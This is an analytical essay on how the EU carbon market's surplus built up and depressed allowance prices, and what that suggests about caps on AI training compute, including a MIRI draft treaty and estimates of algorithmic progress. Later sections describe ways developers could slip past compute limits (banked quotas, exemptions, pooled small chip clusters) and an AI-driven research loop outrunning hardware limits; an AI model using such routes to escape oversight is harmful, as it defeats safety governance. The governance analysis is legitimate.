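Later work supports the view that the carbon market had a small effect. *On the CO2 emissions determinants during the EU ETS*, the power-plant study by Chèze and colleagues, found that the market retained some effect only in Phase I. Alberola co-wrote the study, and she and her colleagues now ranked the recession first among the causes.

The recession added at least about 400 million allowances to the surplus, on Gloaguen and Alberola's low estimate, and up to 891 million if it caused the whole fall in emissions below the 2008 level. The credits added somewhat less than 1,048 million, so they were probably the larger cause. If the fall is measured from 2007 instead, the upper figure for the recession rises to 1,211 million, and either cause could be the larger.

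### What officials and campaigners blamed

In its November 2012 report, the European Commission called the economic crisis "clearly the major cause" of the fall in emissions since 2008 and the generous credit limit "a major driver for the build-up of the surplus". The two statements are compatible because emissions can fall mainly for one reason while the surplus grows mainly for another.

The Commission also expected a surplus of around two billion allowances in 2020, and estimated that without credits it would be only about a quarter of that size. Credits would therefore account for some 1.5 billion, close to the total that firms could use between 2008 and 2020. Their share of the surplus, about three quarters, is higher than the 60 per cent at the end of 2012 because firms would go on using credits after that date, while a cap that fell every year would absorb some of the other spare allowances.

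Carbon Market Watch's *International offsets undermine European climate goals* (2012), a campaign group's press release from the same day, did not make this difference clear. It put the current oversupply at up to two billion allowances and attributed "three quarters or more of this surplus" to credits, but linked that share to 2020 only further down. The group's main complaint was that the Commission proposed tighter limits on credits only for the years after 2020. Its view of the cause was reasonable, although a tighter limit would by then have come too late.

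Sandbag, the other campaign group, also blamed the generous allocation to industry for the surplus. But the overall cap was below 2007 emissions, because the tight allocation to power stations more than offset the generous one to industry.

The dispute over renewables is about what counts as a cause of the surplus. Gloaguen and Alberola wrote their paper partly to answer the European Commission, which they thought had put too much weight on the recession. In its 2014 impact assessment, the Commission agreed that renewables and energy-efficiency policies affect the carbon market, but said it had "anticipated and taken into account" this interaction when it prepared the 2020 climate package.

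The reply makes sense as a matter of planning. If officials expect new wind farms to save 50 million tonnes and set the cap 50 million tonnes lower, wind farms that save that amount leave no spare allowances. If they save 80 million, only the unexpected 30 million adds to the surplus. Gloaguen and Alberola instead counted every tonne that renewables saved beyond the 1990s trend, whether or not anyone had planned for it.

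But the Commission's reply fits Phase III much better than Phase II. Governments drew up the Phase II caps in 2006 and 2007, before the EU adopted the 2020 package, so the package is not evidence that those caps took its renewables target into account. In 2012 the Commission itself had written that the size of the surplus in 2020 would depend largely on the spread of renewables, energy saving and the speed of the economic recovery.

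Gloaguen and Alberola estimate that growth in renewables beyond the earlier trend cut emissions by 380 to 540 million tonnes between 2008 and 2011. If governments had allowed for half of that in their Phase II plans, the other half would have added 190 to 270 million allowances to the surplus. Finding the true proportion would require comparing actual renewables growth with the growth each national plan assumed, which neither side did.

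## How the surplus lowered the allowance price and how long it lasted

The price of an allowance fell from almost €30 in mid-2008 to less than €5 in mid-2013. The surplus grew through most of those five years, but the price did not track it closely. Firms could bank spare allowances, so the price depended on what buyers expected an allowance to be worth years later.

### The price from 2008 to 2013

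The price roughly halved in the winter of 2008–09, before there was any surplus. Firms ended 2008 about 24 million allowances short, but traders could see that factories were losing orders and that emissions would fall. From early 2009 to mid-2011 the price stayed between €12 and €16, although the surplus had passed 500 million allowances by the end of 2010. The price then halved again, dropping below €10 in autumn 2011 and settling around €7 to €8 in 2012.

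The second price fall came in the year the surplus grew by 450 million allowances. European Commission staff suggested that renewed worries about the economy had also made firms less willing to keep spare allowances on their balance sheets, so more firms sold them.

A March 2013 newsletter on I4CE's website gives monthly prices for the next stage.

| Spot price (€) | Feb 2012 | May 2012 | Aug 2012 | Nov 2012 | Feb 2013 |
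|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance | 8.46 | 6.67 | 7.55 | 7.46 | 4.59 |
| CER | 4.47 | 3.58 | 2.90 | 0.89 | 0.15 |

Between February and November 2012, credits lost 80 per cent of their value and allowances only 12 per cent. The limit on credit use kept the two prices apart. The allowance price then fell by 38 per cent in three months, as governments began to auction Phase III allowances in quantity. They sold 3 million in October, 48 million in November, 39 million in December and 60 million in January. Sales in 2012 came to about 90 million, 30 million fewer than the Commission had planned.

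### Why a large surplus did not make allowances worthless

Phase II allowances, unlike those of the trial period, had a future use. If buyers require a yearly return of r and expect to need or sell an allowance in n years, then

Price today = expected later price ÷ (1 + r)^n

If today's price were lower than this, traders could profit by buying allowances and holding them. If it were higher, holders would sell.

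The later price was unlikely to be zero, because the cap would fall every year from 2013. The Commission projected in 2010 that emissions would exceed the cap in the 2020s and that firms would use up the surplus by 2025 or 2030, depending on how much governments supported renewable energy. It projected a 2020 price of €16.50 to €25 in 2008 money, or about €21 to €32 with inflation.

Even so, allowances were cheaper than this reasoning suggests. In May 2012 a contract for delivery in December 2012 cost €6.91 and one for December 2015 cost €8.33, a rise of 6.4 per cent a year. Discounting the projected 2020 price at that rate gives €13 to €19 for early 2012, when allowances cost about €7. Buyers who expected the projected price would have valued allowances at €7 only if they required a return of 15 to 21 per cent a year.

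The contract prices don't show what price people expected in 2020. A bank can borrow money, buy an allowance and sell it for delivery in three years, so competition between banks keeps the contract price close to today's price plus interest. Traders may have expected a lower 2020 price than the Commission did, because growth forecasts had worsened since 2010. They may also have wanted a high return for the risk of holding allowances.

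### Who was willing to hold the surplus

Power companies had the clearest reason to hold allowances, because from 2011 they needed them for electricity they had already sold for delivery from 2013 onwards. The Commission's hypothetical generator emits 100 tonnes and gets 99 free allowances a year until 2012. It has to buy 26 allowances on the market in 2011 and 51 in 2012, but from 2013 auctions meet nearly all its needs.

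Hedging therefore supported the price most in 2011 and 2012, then stopped absorbing more of the surplus. By the end of 2012 the generator holds 75 allowances, 50 for its 2013 emissions and 25 for 2014. Power and heat plants emitted about 1.1 billion tonnes a year, so if all of them had hedged like this, they would have held about 800 million allowances, less than half of the almost two billion on the market.

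*Banking of Surplus Emissions Allowances* (Neuhoff, Schopp and colleagues, 2012) uses this limit to explain the price fall. It forecast a surplus of 2.7 billion allowances by 2013 or 2014. Power companies used the early surplus for hedging, and industrial firms saved some of their free allowances. Once the surplus outgrew these uses, the rest had to go to speculators, who wanted a higher return. The paper treats hedging demand as a range, because a company can cover an advance sale with coal power or with nuclear, hydroelectric or wind power, which need no allowances. Banks that buy allowances and sell them forward don't add to demand, since they pass the allowances on.

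If everyone expects an allowance to cost €20 in 2020, a buyer who accepts a return of 5 per cent a year will pay about €13.50 in 2012, but one who wants 15 per cent will pay only about €6.50. The price can therefore halve with no change in the expected later price if the last allowances have to be held by buyers who want a higher return. The rates are invented, but the two prices are close to those before and after the fall of 2011.

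The economist Salant objected that fear of rule changes could explain the price movements equally well, according to *Procrastinating Reform*, a paper on the later reserve. Delaying auctions should raise the price if it fell because too few buyers wanted to hold so many allowances. But Salant doubted that moving allowances between years would help much if buyers feared that politicians would change the rules.

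### What moved the price from month to month

Koch, Fuss and colleagues (2014), in *Causes of the EU ETS price drop*, tested how well the recession, renewables and international credits explain the price. They used monthly data from January 2008 to October 2013 and related the percentage change in the price of allowances for delivery the following December to:

- economic conditions, measured by the Economic Sentiment Indicator (an EU index based on business surveys) or by an index of European share prices;
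- gas and coal prices, or the carbon price at which gas and coal power stations would cost the same to run;
- growth in electricity from wind and solar, and separately from hydroelectric dams, in eight countries;
- the number of CERs that the UN board had issued in the previous month.

Together the variables explained about 10 per cent of the variation in monthly price changes, after adjusting for the number of variables. Economic conditions accounted for about 40 per cent of the explained variation, and wind and solar for 23 per cent. A 1 per cent fall in the sentiment index was associated with a fall of about 1.2 per cent in the allowance price. Growth of 1 per cent in wind and solar power was associated with a price fall of 0.11 to 0.15 per cent, a far smaller effect than earlier simulations had suggested. One simulation estimated that renewables lowered the price by €46 in 2008 and by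 over €100 in 2010.

Past industrial production had no significant effect on the allowance price when Koch and colleagues used it in place of the sentiment index. This fits a market in which traders act on expectations, and the price had already halved before the 2009 emissions data existed.

Credits had a statistically significant but tiny effect on the allowance price. The published coefficient implies that doubling the CERs issued in one month lowered the price by about 0.5 per cent the next month. Koch and colleagues concluded that credits had probably not been decisive, perhaps because governments had assumed full use of the credit limit when they set the caps, in which case only the timing of credit use would have been a surprise.

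*Carbon price drop* (2014), a Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research press release subtitled "recession innocent", made the stronger claim that the recession and renewables accounted for at most 10 per cent of the decline in prices. Koch and colleagues had instead measured how much of the month-to-month variation in prices their variables explained.

Suppose a steady cause lowers a price by 2 per cent every month, while random jumps of up to 10 per cent in either direction cancel out over time. After five years the price has fallen by 70 per cent, entirely because of the steady cause. But because that cause never varies, it explains none of the variation between months, and a study like this one would attribute all of it to chance.

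A better test of the whole fall is to multiply each effect by how much its variable changed over the six years. The sentiment index fell by roughly 1 per cent a year on average, which would have lowered the price by about 7 per cent in total. Wind and solar growth would have lowered it by another 5 per cent. The price fell by about three-quarters, so this test also leaves most of the fall unexplained.

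But the equation has no term for the surplus. The 2009 recession left firms with unused allowances that they still held after business confidence recovered. In the equation, a recovery in confidence raises the price by as much as the slump lowered it. The equation can therefore miss the lasting effect that banking would lead one to expect from a temporary slump.

The result for credits is weaker still:

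- CERs that the UN board issued stand in for CERs that firms surrendered, although European installations had surrendered only about half of those issued by early 2012.
- Joint Implementation credits (ERUs) are missing because Koch and colleagues found only yearly data. The newsletter on I4CE's website lists monthly totals for 2012, and they include 331 million ERUs issued in December 2012 and January 2013 alone.
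- A small monthly effect can add up. The UN board issued about 2.5 times as many CERs in 2011 as in each of the three years before. On the published coefficient, a lasting increase of that size would lower the price by about 7 per cent a year.
- If traders already knew in 2009 that firms would use most of the credit limit, the price had fallen by then, and later deliveries would have had little left to change.

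The finding is therefore compatible with credits making up more than half of the surplus.

Koch and colleagues then added eight policy announcements, including the ban on some industrial-gas credits, a proposed energy efficiency law and the plan to delay auctions. This raised the share of variation explained to 44 per cent. Announcements of tighter supply should have raised the price, but the plan to delay auctions and a December 2012 report on deeper reforms both coincided with sharp falls. Koch and colleagues took this as a first sign that traders did not trust the EU to follow through.

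The jump to 44 per cent overstates the announcements' effect. The equation includes a marker for the month of each announcement, which picks up anything unusual about that month's price, whether or not the announcement caused it. The reform announcements of late 2012 came in the same months as the first large Phase III auctions and a large inflow of ERUs. Koch and colleagues warned that monthly data might be too coarse to isolate the effect of one day's news.

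A 2016 follow-up study found further evidence that political news moved the price, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *EU-ETS will need tweaking after climate treaty*. Ottmar Edenhofer, who worked on both studies, said emissions trading had become "a betting shop for political decisions", in which even rumours could move prices. He recommended a minimum price.

### Two readings of a low price

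The European Commission received 232 responses when it consulted on reform in 2013. Some respondents argued that a low price meant firms had little left to do to meet the target. A cap fixes the quantity of emissions, and the market finds the cheapest way to stay within it, so the price should fall in a recession. Most energy-intensive industries wanted no intervention before 2021.

Others argued that low-carbon investment needs a substantial carbon price to pay for itself. By Koch and colleagues' figures, coal power emits about 0.95 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour and gas power about 0.41. At an allowance price of €5, the carbon cost of coal power is therefore only €2.70 per megawatt-hour higher than that of gas power, compared with €16 higher at €30. In early 2013, German electricity for delivery in 2014 sold for about €42 per megawatt-hour, so a €2.70 difference was unlikely to change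 anyone's choice of power station.

Governments also had a financial interest in the price. Commission staff estimated that each €1 fall in the allowance price would cost governments about €9 billion in auction revenue between 2013 and 2020. Some respondents suspected that this was why the Commission wanted reform.

The low price showed that firms could meet the target up to 2020 cheaply, but it was weaker evidence about the cost of cuts in later decades. A power station built in 2013 might run until 2050, by which time the cap was due to be about 70 per cent below 2005 emissions. If investors had expected the EU to keep to that cap and the cuts to be expensive, they would have bought allowances to hold, which would have raised the price. Either they thought deep cuts would be cheap, or they wanted a very high return for holding allowances, or they doubted that the cap would last.

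The I4CE newsletter favoured the last explanation. EU law set the cap to fall by 1.74 per cent a year after 2020 but also allowed politicians to renegotiate it. The newsletter recommended settling the post-2020 cap early and leaving the Phase III rules alone so that firms could rely on them.

### How the surplus shrank

In January 2014, the Commission expected a surplus of about two billion allowances to remain in 2020 without further reform. The European Parliament and the governments were still considering a plan to delay auctions, known as back-loading. Staff had compared delays of 400 million, 900 million and 1.2 billion allowances, and the EU chose 900 million. It withheld 400 million in 2014, 300 million in 2015 and 200 million in 2016. Under the original plan, governments would have sold them in 2019 and 2020, which would have brought the surplus back.

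Instead, the EU put them into the Market Stability Reserve. Vivid Economics' *Review of the EU ETS Market Stability Reserve* (2021), written for the European Commission, found that supply was below emissions in every year of Phase III except 2013. By 2019 the surplus was 29 per cent below its 2013 peak. The reserve began operating that year and withheld 265 million allowances from auctions between January and August, then 397 million over the next twelve months.

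The price stayed below €10 until 2018. Vivid Economics attributed the rise that followed to a combination of reforms, including the delayed auctions, a faster decline in the cap, the end of international credits and a new rule that would cancel part of the reserve. The reserve had not yet withheld any allowances when the price began to rise, so its early effect must have come through expectations.

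The COVID-19 pandemic caused the first large fall in demand that the reserve had to handle. The reserve reacts slowly by design. The Commission published the surplus for 2020 in May 2021, and the reserve then withheld 24 per cent of it between September 2021 and August 2022. If the pandemic left 100 million extra allowances, the reserve would take 24 million in the first round, 18 million in the second and 14 million in the third, or just over half in total.

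Traders knew the reserve's rule, so even before the cuts took effect they could expect fewer allowances at future auctions and hold on to those they had. Vivid Economics concluded that the reserve had helped the market withstand the shock. In 2009, by contrast, no rule withheld the allowances that firms no longer needed, and firms could keep adding international credits.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reserve, because the EU announced in September 2020 that it would tighten its 2030 climate target. Vivid Economics cites analysts and traders who saw the prospect of tighter targets as the main reason for the price rise of recent years, and the reserve as a reinforcing factor. By 2020, firms also had only one year left to use international credits.

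According to the European Commission's latest count, published in June 2026, 1,023,494,202 allowances were in circulation at the end of 2025. That is about 125 million fewer than a year earlier and 58 per cent of what firms carried out of Phase II. The 2025 and Phase II figures differ in scope because the count has included airlines and shipping since 2024.

The reserve withholds 24 per cent of the surplus when the surplus exceeds 1,096 million allowances. If the surplus is between 833 million and 1,096 million, the reserve withholds only the part above 833 million. Carbon Pulse's *EU’s Market Stability Reserve to withdraw another 190.5 mln allowances from ETS* (2026) reported that the surplus had dropped below the upper threshold for the first time. The reserve will therefore take 190 million allowances between September 2026 and August 2027, 85 million fewer than the year before.

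Under one of the Commission's 2010 projections, firms would have used up the surplus by 2025. But more than a billion allowances remained at the end of that year, even though the reserve had withheld more than two billion. Not all of these are excess, because power companies need a stock for hedging, and the reserve neither withholds nor releases allowances when the surplus is between 400 and 833 million. Since 2023 the EU has cancelled any allowances in the reserve above 400 million, including 271 million at the start of 2025. In April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop these cancellations, which would keep the withheld allowances available for later release.

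## How a cap on AI computing power could stop restraining developers

The EU's cap stopped restraining firms because they emitted less than planners had expected and could surrender international credits as well as allowances. A cap on computing power could stop restraining developers for the same reasons. It could also fail to limit AI capability even if developers use all the computing power it allows, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation.

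### Limits per training run and limits on the total

Engineers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Training an AI model means running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, took about 3 × 10^24 (3 followed by 24 zeros) FLOP.

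A per-run limit sets the most computation that may go into training one model. A total limit sets how much computation a developer or a state may use in a year, or how many AI chips it may own or buy. The EU's carbon cap is a total limit, since a power station could emit as much as it liked if it surrendered enough allowances. A per-run limit works more like a speed limit. A developer that trains a model below the limit gains no right to exceed it later, and any number of training runs may reach it.

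Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty in some detail. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would apply these rules:

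- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Further training of a model that already existed when the treaty took effect may use at most 10^23 FLOP.
- Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must sit in a monitored facility.
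- The coalition's council may limit the number of AI chips that factories make each year.

Only the limit on chip production resembles the EU's cap, and it is optional. The rule on 16 chips supports the training limits, because a banned run would be very slow for a group small enough to escape monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

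This ban would restrain developers from its first day, because by mid-2025 they had already trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10^24 FLOP each. The EU, by contrast, set its Phase II cap only about 5 per cent below 2007 emissions. Scher and colleagues conceded in November 2025 that the political will for such a treaty did not exist, and suggested building up to it in stages.

Proposals differ widely on where a ban should start. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, and only four give a number. The MIRI draft would start the ban at 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block large training runs through controls on chips, would start it at 10^25. The other two would start it at 10^27, a thousand times the MIRI figure.

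Those two proposals also ban processing speeds above 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the speeds of 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. At the higher speed, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take almost four months. At the lower speed it would take more than three years, so the speed limit would in practice stop developers well before they reached the limit on total training compute.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development, modelled partly on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *Taking control* (2023) recommended a ban above 10^24 FLOP and regulation above a lower threshold. Other plans, reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), would let only a single international laboratory train models above a set threshold. The thresholds vary so much partly because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous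 capabilities, as Scher and colleagues admit.

### What a slump in demand would leave behind

The effect of a slump on a compute cap depends on which quantity the cap limits. If the cap limits the compute used in each training run, a slump cannot build up a surplus. Suppose investors lose interest in AI and developers train only small models for two years. The limit restrains nobody during that time, but it is unchanged when investment returns, and no developer has saved up a right to exceed it. None of the MIRI draft's articles on training, chips and research creates a quota that a state could save or sell.

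A limit on total computation could have the same problem the EU had in 2009. The next table shows a hypothetical developer that may use 100 units of computation a year but wants less than that in years 2 and 3.

| Year | Computation wanted | Used if quotas expire | Used if quotas are bankable | Quota banked at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
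| 3 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 4 | 150 | 100 | 150 | 30 |
| 5 | 150 | 100 | 130 | 0 |
| Total | 520 | 420 | 500 | |

If the developer can bank its 80 unused units instead of losing them, it uses all of them in the boom and exceeds the yearly limit by half in year 4.

The developer can do this only if it has enough chips. Idle chip time can't be saved for later, so using 150 units in year 4 takes one and a half times as much hardware as using 100. European power stations had plenty of idle capacity after the recession and could have burned more coal immediately. A compute quota saved during a slump is a danger only where the chips could do much more work than the yearly quota allows.

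A surplus of chips can also outlast a slump. If the cap limits how many chips factories may make, and they keep making the full number while demand is weak, the unsold chips pile up and are available as soon as demand returns. Unlike allowances, chips lose value with age. Scher and colleagues put a chip's useful life at only a few years, and a chip stored through a long slump would have to compete with better ones.

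Idle chips would also make it quicker to break a per-run limit. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for 16 H100s, a data centre with 100,000 of them needs under three hours to reach 10^24 FLOP and about four months to reach 10^27. At that scale, only the law and inspectors could prevent the owner from carrying out a banned run. The draft's optional limit on chip production is meant to keep countries from stockpiling enough chips to leave the treaty and build a dangerous system quickly.

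Trained models last longer than either chips or unused quotas. A model is a file of numbers that does not wear out, and no treaty could take back the many large models that developers have already published. The MIRI draft therefore limits further training of old models to a tenth of what it allows for new ones. Developers trained the old models without limits before the treaty, so carrying them over is as if the EU had let firms bring spare allowances from before 2008 into Phase II.

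A surplus of compute quotas might disappear sooner than the EU's did. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train the leading models grows four- to fivefold each year. If developers had saved a year's quota of 100 units and their demand then rose to 400 units a year while the quota stayed the same, they would use up the savings in four months. European emissions were falling in the 2010s, which is one reason the EU's surplus shrank so slowly.

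The outcome is much worse if officials expect such growth and raise the quotas to match. If quotas were 100, 400 and 1,600 units over three years but demand stayed at 100 units a year, 1,800 units would be left unused. That surplus would cover 18 years of demand, whereas the EU's surplus at the end of 2012 was about one year's emissions. EU governments made a milder version of this mistake when they fixed their allocations before the recession. All of this is inferred from the carbon market, and the computing quantities are invented.

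### A cap that stays full while capability rises

Carbon caps and compute caps differ most in how better technology affects them. If a steelworks halves the coal it needs to make the same amount of steel, its emissions halve and it has spare allowances. The allowance price may fall, but the climate is no worse off than the cap allows, because the cap directly limits the emissions that cause the harm.

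A cap on computing power limits harm only indirectly. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a trained system can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit computation, which inspectors can count. The link between computation and harm changes as algorithms improve. *Taking control* noted in 2023 that new techniques regularly make AI systems more powerful at a given level of computation.

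Suppose a developer may use 10^24 FLOP per run, and someone finds a method that halves the computation needed for the same result. The developer could build its old model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and leave half the limit unused, which would be slack in the EU sense. But it has more reason to use the full 10^24 and build a model that would previously have taken 2 × 10^24. An official checking its records would find that it had used the full limit without exceeding it.

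Demand for computation might even grow, because developers will find more projects worth paying for if each unit produces a better model. Under a total cap with tradable quotas, the quota price could then rise even as the cap limited capability less. The EU's surplus was visible in the public registry and in a falling price, but an official who relied on the same two signals for a compute cap could miss the problem. This too is inference, and it is unclear how much demand would rise.

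Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from a research group that tracks AI trends, explains how researchers measure the effect. They ask how much computation a developer would have needed with the old methods to match the new model, and call that quantity effective compute. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, then

Effective compute after t years = physical compute × g^t

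To keep effective compute constant, regulators would have to divide the limit by g every year, a yearly cut of 1 − 1/g. The table applies this to a ban at 10^24 FLOP, using three values of g that published estimates support. Its last column uses Scher and colleagues' assumptions about the speed of 16 H100s, the largest group of chips their draft leaves unmonitored.

| Yearly gain g | Effective compute of a 10^24 run after three years | Yearly cut that would offset the gain | Limit after three such cuts | Time 16 H100s need to reach that limit |
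|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 67% | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 6 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 83% | 4.6 × 10^21 | 3 days |
| 16 | 4.1 × 10^27 | 94% | 2.4 × 10^20 | 4 hours |

The EU's cap fell by 1.74 per cent a year from 2013. A compute limit that fell at that pace would offset efficiency gains of about 1.8 per cent a year, but the smallest gain in the table, g = 3, is 200 per cent a year. At g = 6, a limit that kept pace with efficiency gains would drop within three years below 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring of training begins under the MIRI draft. Anyone with a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of chips could then exceed the limit in a few days.

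Scher and colleagues reach the same conclusion, assuming that training becomes three times as efficient each year. The largest group of chips that can safely go unmonitored also shrinks to a third of its size each year, so after three years it is less than a single H100. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be powerful enough to matter, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. Their draft therefore also bans research that would make training much more efficient, which amounts to trying to hold g near 1.

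Better hardware creates a similar problem for limits on the number of chips, because 10,000 chips of a newer design may do several times the work of 10,000 old ones. A limit in FLOP avoids this because it counts operations. The MIRI draft avoids it for groups of chips by measuring them in H100-equivalents, and it also bans research into faster AI chips.

### How fast algorithms improve

Until 2025 the usual estimate of g was about 3, from a 2024 paper on models from 2012 to 2023. Estimates from late 2025 are higher, with very wide ranges.

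Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on one scale of capability. No single test covers both old and new models, since the old ones fail the hard tests and the new ones get full marks on the easy ones. They combined 1,324 scores on 38 tests, on the assumption that a model's score depends on the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty. They then related ability C to training computation F:

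C = k × log F + b

Here k is the ability a developer gains by scaling up, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, in three generations of its LLaMA family. They then measured how quickly b rose among leading models, which was about 0.30 units a year. Dividing by the average k of 0.168 gives the yearly gain:

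g = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k. The first two LLaMA generations imply annual gains by factors of 5 and 4, but the third implies a factor of 20, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why. Allowing for statistical error as well, they give a range from 1 (no gain) to 50. Their central figure rises to 9 if they follow the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones.

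The same equation can be used to estimate how much a per-run limit would slow progress. Leading models gained about 0.55 units a year as computation grew. With computation fixed, Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 units a year. A gain of 1.05 units, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, would then take three and a half years instead of just under two. On this central estimate, a limit that everyone obeyed would remove less than half of the progress. The estimate ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so the limit could remove most of the progress or almost none.

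MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the computation needed to match a model's ability falls once someone has built that model. Aaron Scher, who wrote the paper and co-wrote the draft treaty, grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten tests. For each score, he tracked the least computation that had been enough to reach it over time. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement of each group's reliability was about 60-fold. Taking other research into account, he expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

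The groups behind these averages imply gains ranging from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, because some rest on only two or three record-setting models. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that such a wide spread showed the method was unreliable. He also suspected that two models, both known for using a lot of computation inefficiently, had driven the result. Scher removed both, which gave a weighted average of 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, and Shah withdrew that part of his criticism.

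Other objections from Shah are still valid. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on published tests, which makes the gains look larger than they are. Newer models also do more computation each time someone uses them, which a count of training computation leaves out. Still, Shah agreed that 3 was too low for this kind of progress. He forecast that by the end of September 2026 a developer would match a particular 2025 DeepSeek model with about a thirteenth of its training computation.

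| Estimate | What it measures | Central value of g | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Progress among the most capable models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues | Progress among models with the best algorithms | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| MIRI | Cost of matching an existing model | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI | All training, author's best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three estimates of algorithmic progress, each about threefold a year, that seem to confirm one another. It argues that two of them concern the cost of training a model and the third the cost of running it. The distinction matters for caps because a per-run limit on training does not restrict the computation used to run models, while a limit on total computation covers both.

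### Whether the cap itself would slow algorithms

All these estimates come from years when developers' use of computation was growing. Some of the gains may depend on that growth, in which case a cap would reduce g as well as physical compute.

*On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this by training older and newer kinds of model at several scales. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about a sixth as much computation as its predecessor, the LSTM, in small runs, according to Epoch AI, and one twenty-sixth as much in runs 30 times larger. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the total gain from the LSTM to a modern Transformer exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from two innovations whose advantage grows with scale, and the many small improvements contribute less than a tenth.

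On this account, developers made a few important discoveries and then benefited from them by spending more on computation. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* infers that algorithms would have appeared to improve much less without the growth in computation. If so, a fixed limit would hold capability back more than one would expect from Ho and colleagues' figure of 0.3 units a year, because their equation treats an efficiency gain as the same at every scale.

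The evidence for this is thin. The experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, so the result for 10^23 FLOP is an extrapolation by a factor of 100,000. They also did not test improvements in training data, which Epoch AI suspects caused much of the progress. Epoch AI also observes that models have recently improved without much growth in training computation, which is hard to explain if the gains come from scale. Even at the 2.23-fold yearly gain that the experiments imply, a cap would have to fall by 55 per cent a year to keep effective compute constant.

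MIRI's range of 16 to 60 is probably too high for the frontier under a strict cap. Matching an existing model takes little computation partly because developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its larger model's abilities for 3 per cent of the training computation. If a treaty stopped everyone from building larger models, developers would have no new ones to copy. The high rates would still apply to the abilities of existing models, so a limit meant to stop more developers from gaining those abilities would weaken fastest.

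The opposite danger is that AI systems take over the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a loop in which AI systems improve algorithms, which in turn produce better AI systems. If the loop speeds up on its own, limits on hardware would no longer matter, and the yearly gain would rise instead of staying fixed. Gains of 3-fold, 6-fold and 12-fold in successive years, for example, multiply to 216-fold, the same as three years of 6-fold gains. Epoch AI's author leans against such an explosion because progress in algorithms may need more computation, but puts the chance of a gain of about 100,000-fold in one year at 15 per cent.

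Ho and colleagues' factor of 6 a year is a reasonable central estimate for a per-run limit that everyone obeys, though the experiments on scale suggest that the true figure could be nearer 2. At either rate, the limit would need to be cut by at least half each year to keep its effect.

### What would play the part of offset credits

In the EU, each offset credit a firm surrendered let it keep one more allowance. A compute cap would have the same weakness if developers could cover some of their computation with something other than their quota. Some possible equivalents of these credits appear in the MIRI draft, and others are inferred from the carbon market.

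| Counterpart | Basis | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt uses | MIRI draft | Approved runs above 10^24 FLOP, with no overall maximum |
| Small groups of chips | MIRI draft | Unmonitored training on up to 16 H100-equivalents at a time |
| Chips outside the agreement | Inference; the draft restricts chip sales to outsiders | Training in countries that never signed |
| Credits for retired hardware | Inference; the draft has none | New chips in exchange for scrapped ones |

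The draft's technical body could exempt safe activities, such as safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology, and let them exceed the ban's limit. Under a per-run limit, exempting one model does not free computation for another. But a developer could describe a general-purpose model as a medical one, much as CDM developers wrote generous baselines. Under the draft, officials would supervise exempt runs that exceed the limit, and the United States and China could each veto an exemption.

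Exempting some work from a cap on total computing lets the total rise, even if companies report the exempt work honestly. Suppose a company has a quota of 100 units and uses 70 for general-purpose models and 30 for medical ones. If the regulator then exempts medical work, the company can spend all 100 on general-purpose models and use 130 units altogether. Offset credits left a cement plant with extra allowances in the same way, but each credit was supposed to represent a cut in emissions somewhere else, whereas no cut offsets the exempt computing.

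Small groups of chips would matter only if developers could combine them. One group of 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but a hundred such groups, working together with no loss of efficiency, would need about a week. The draft forbids combining groups in this way and counts chips that work together as one group wherever they are. It also bans research into training methods that would let developers spread a run over many sites. As algorithms improved, developers would need to combine fewer groups to reach the same result.

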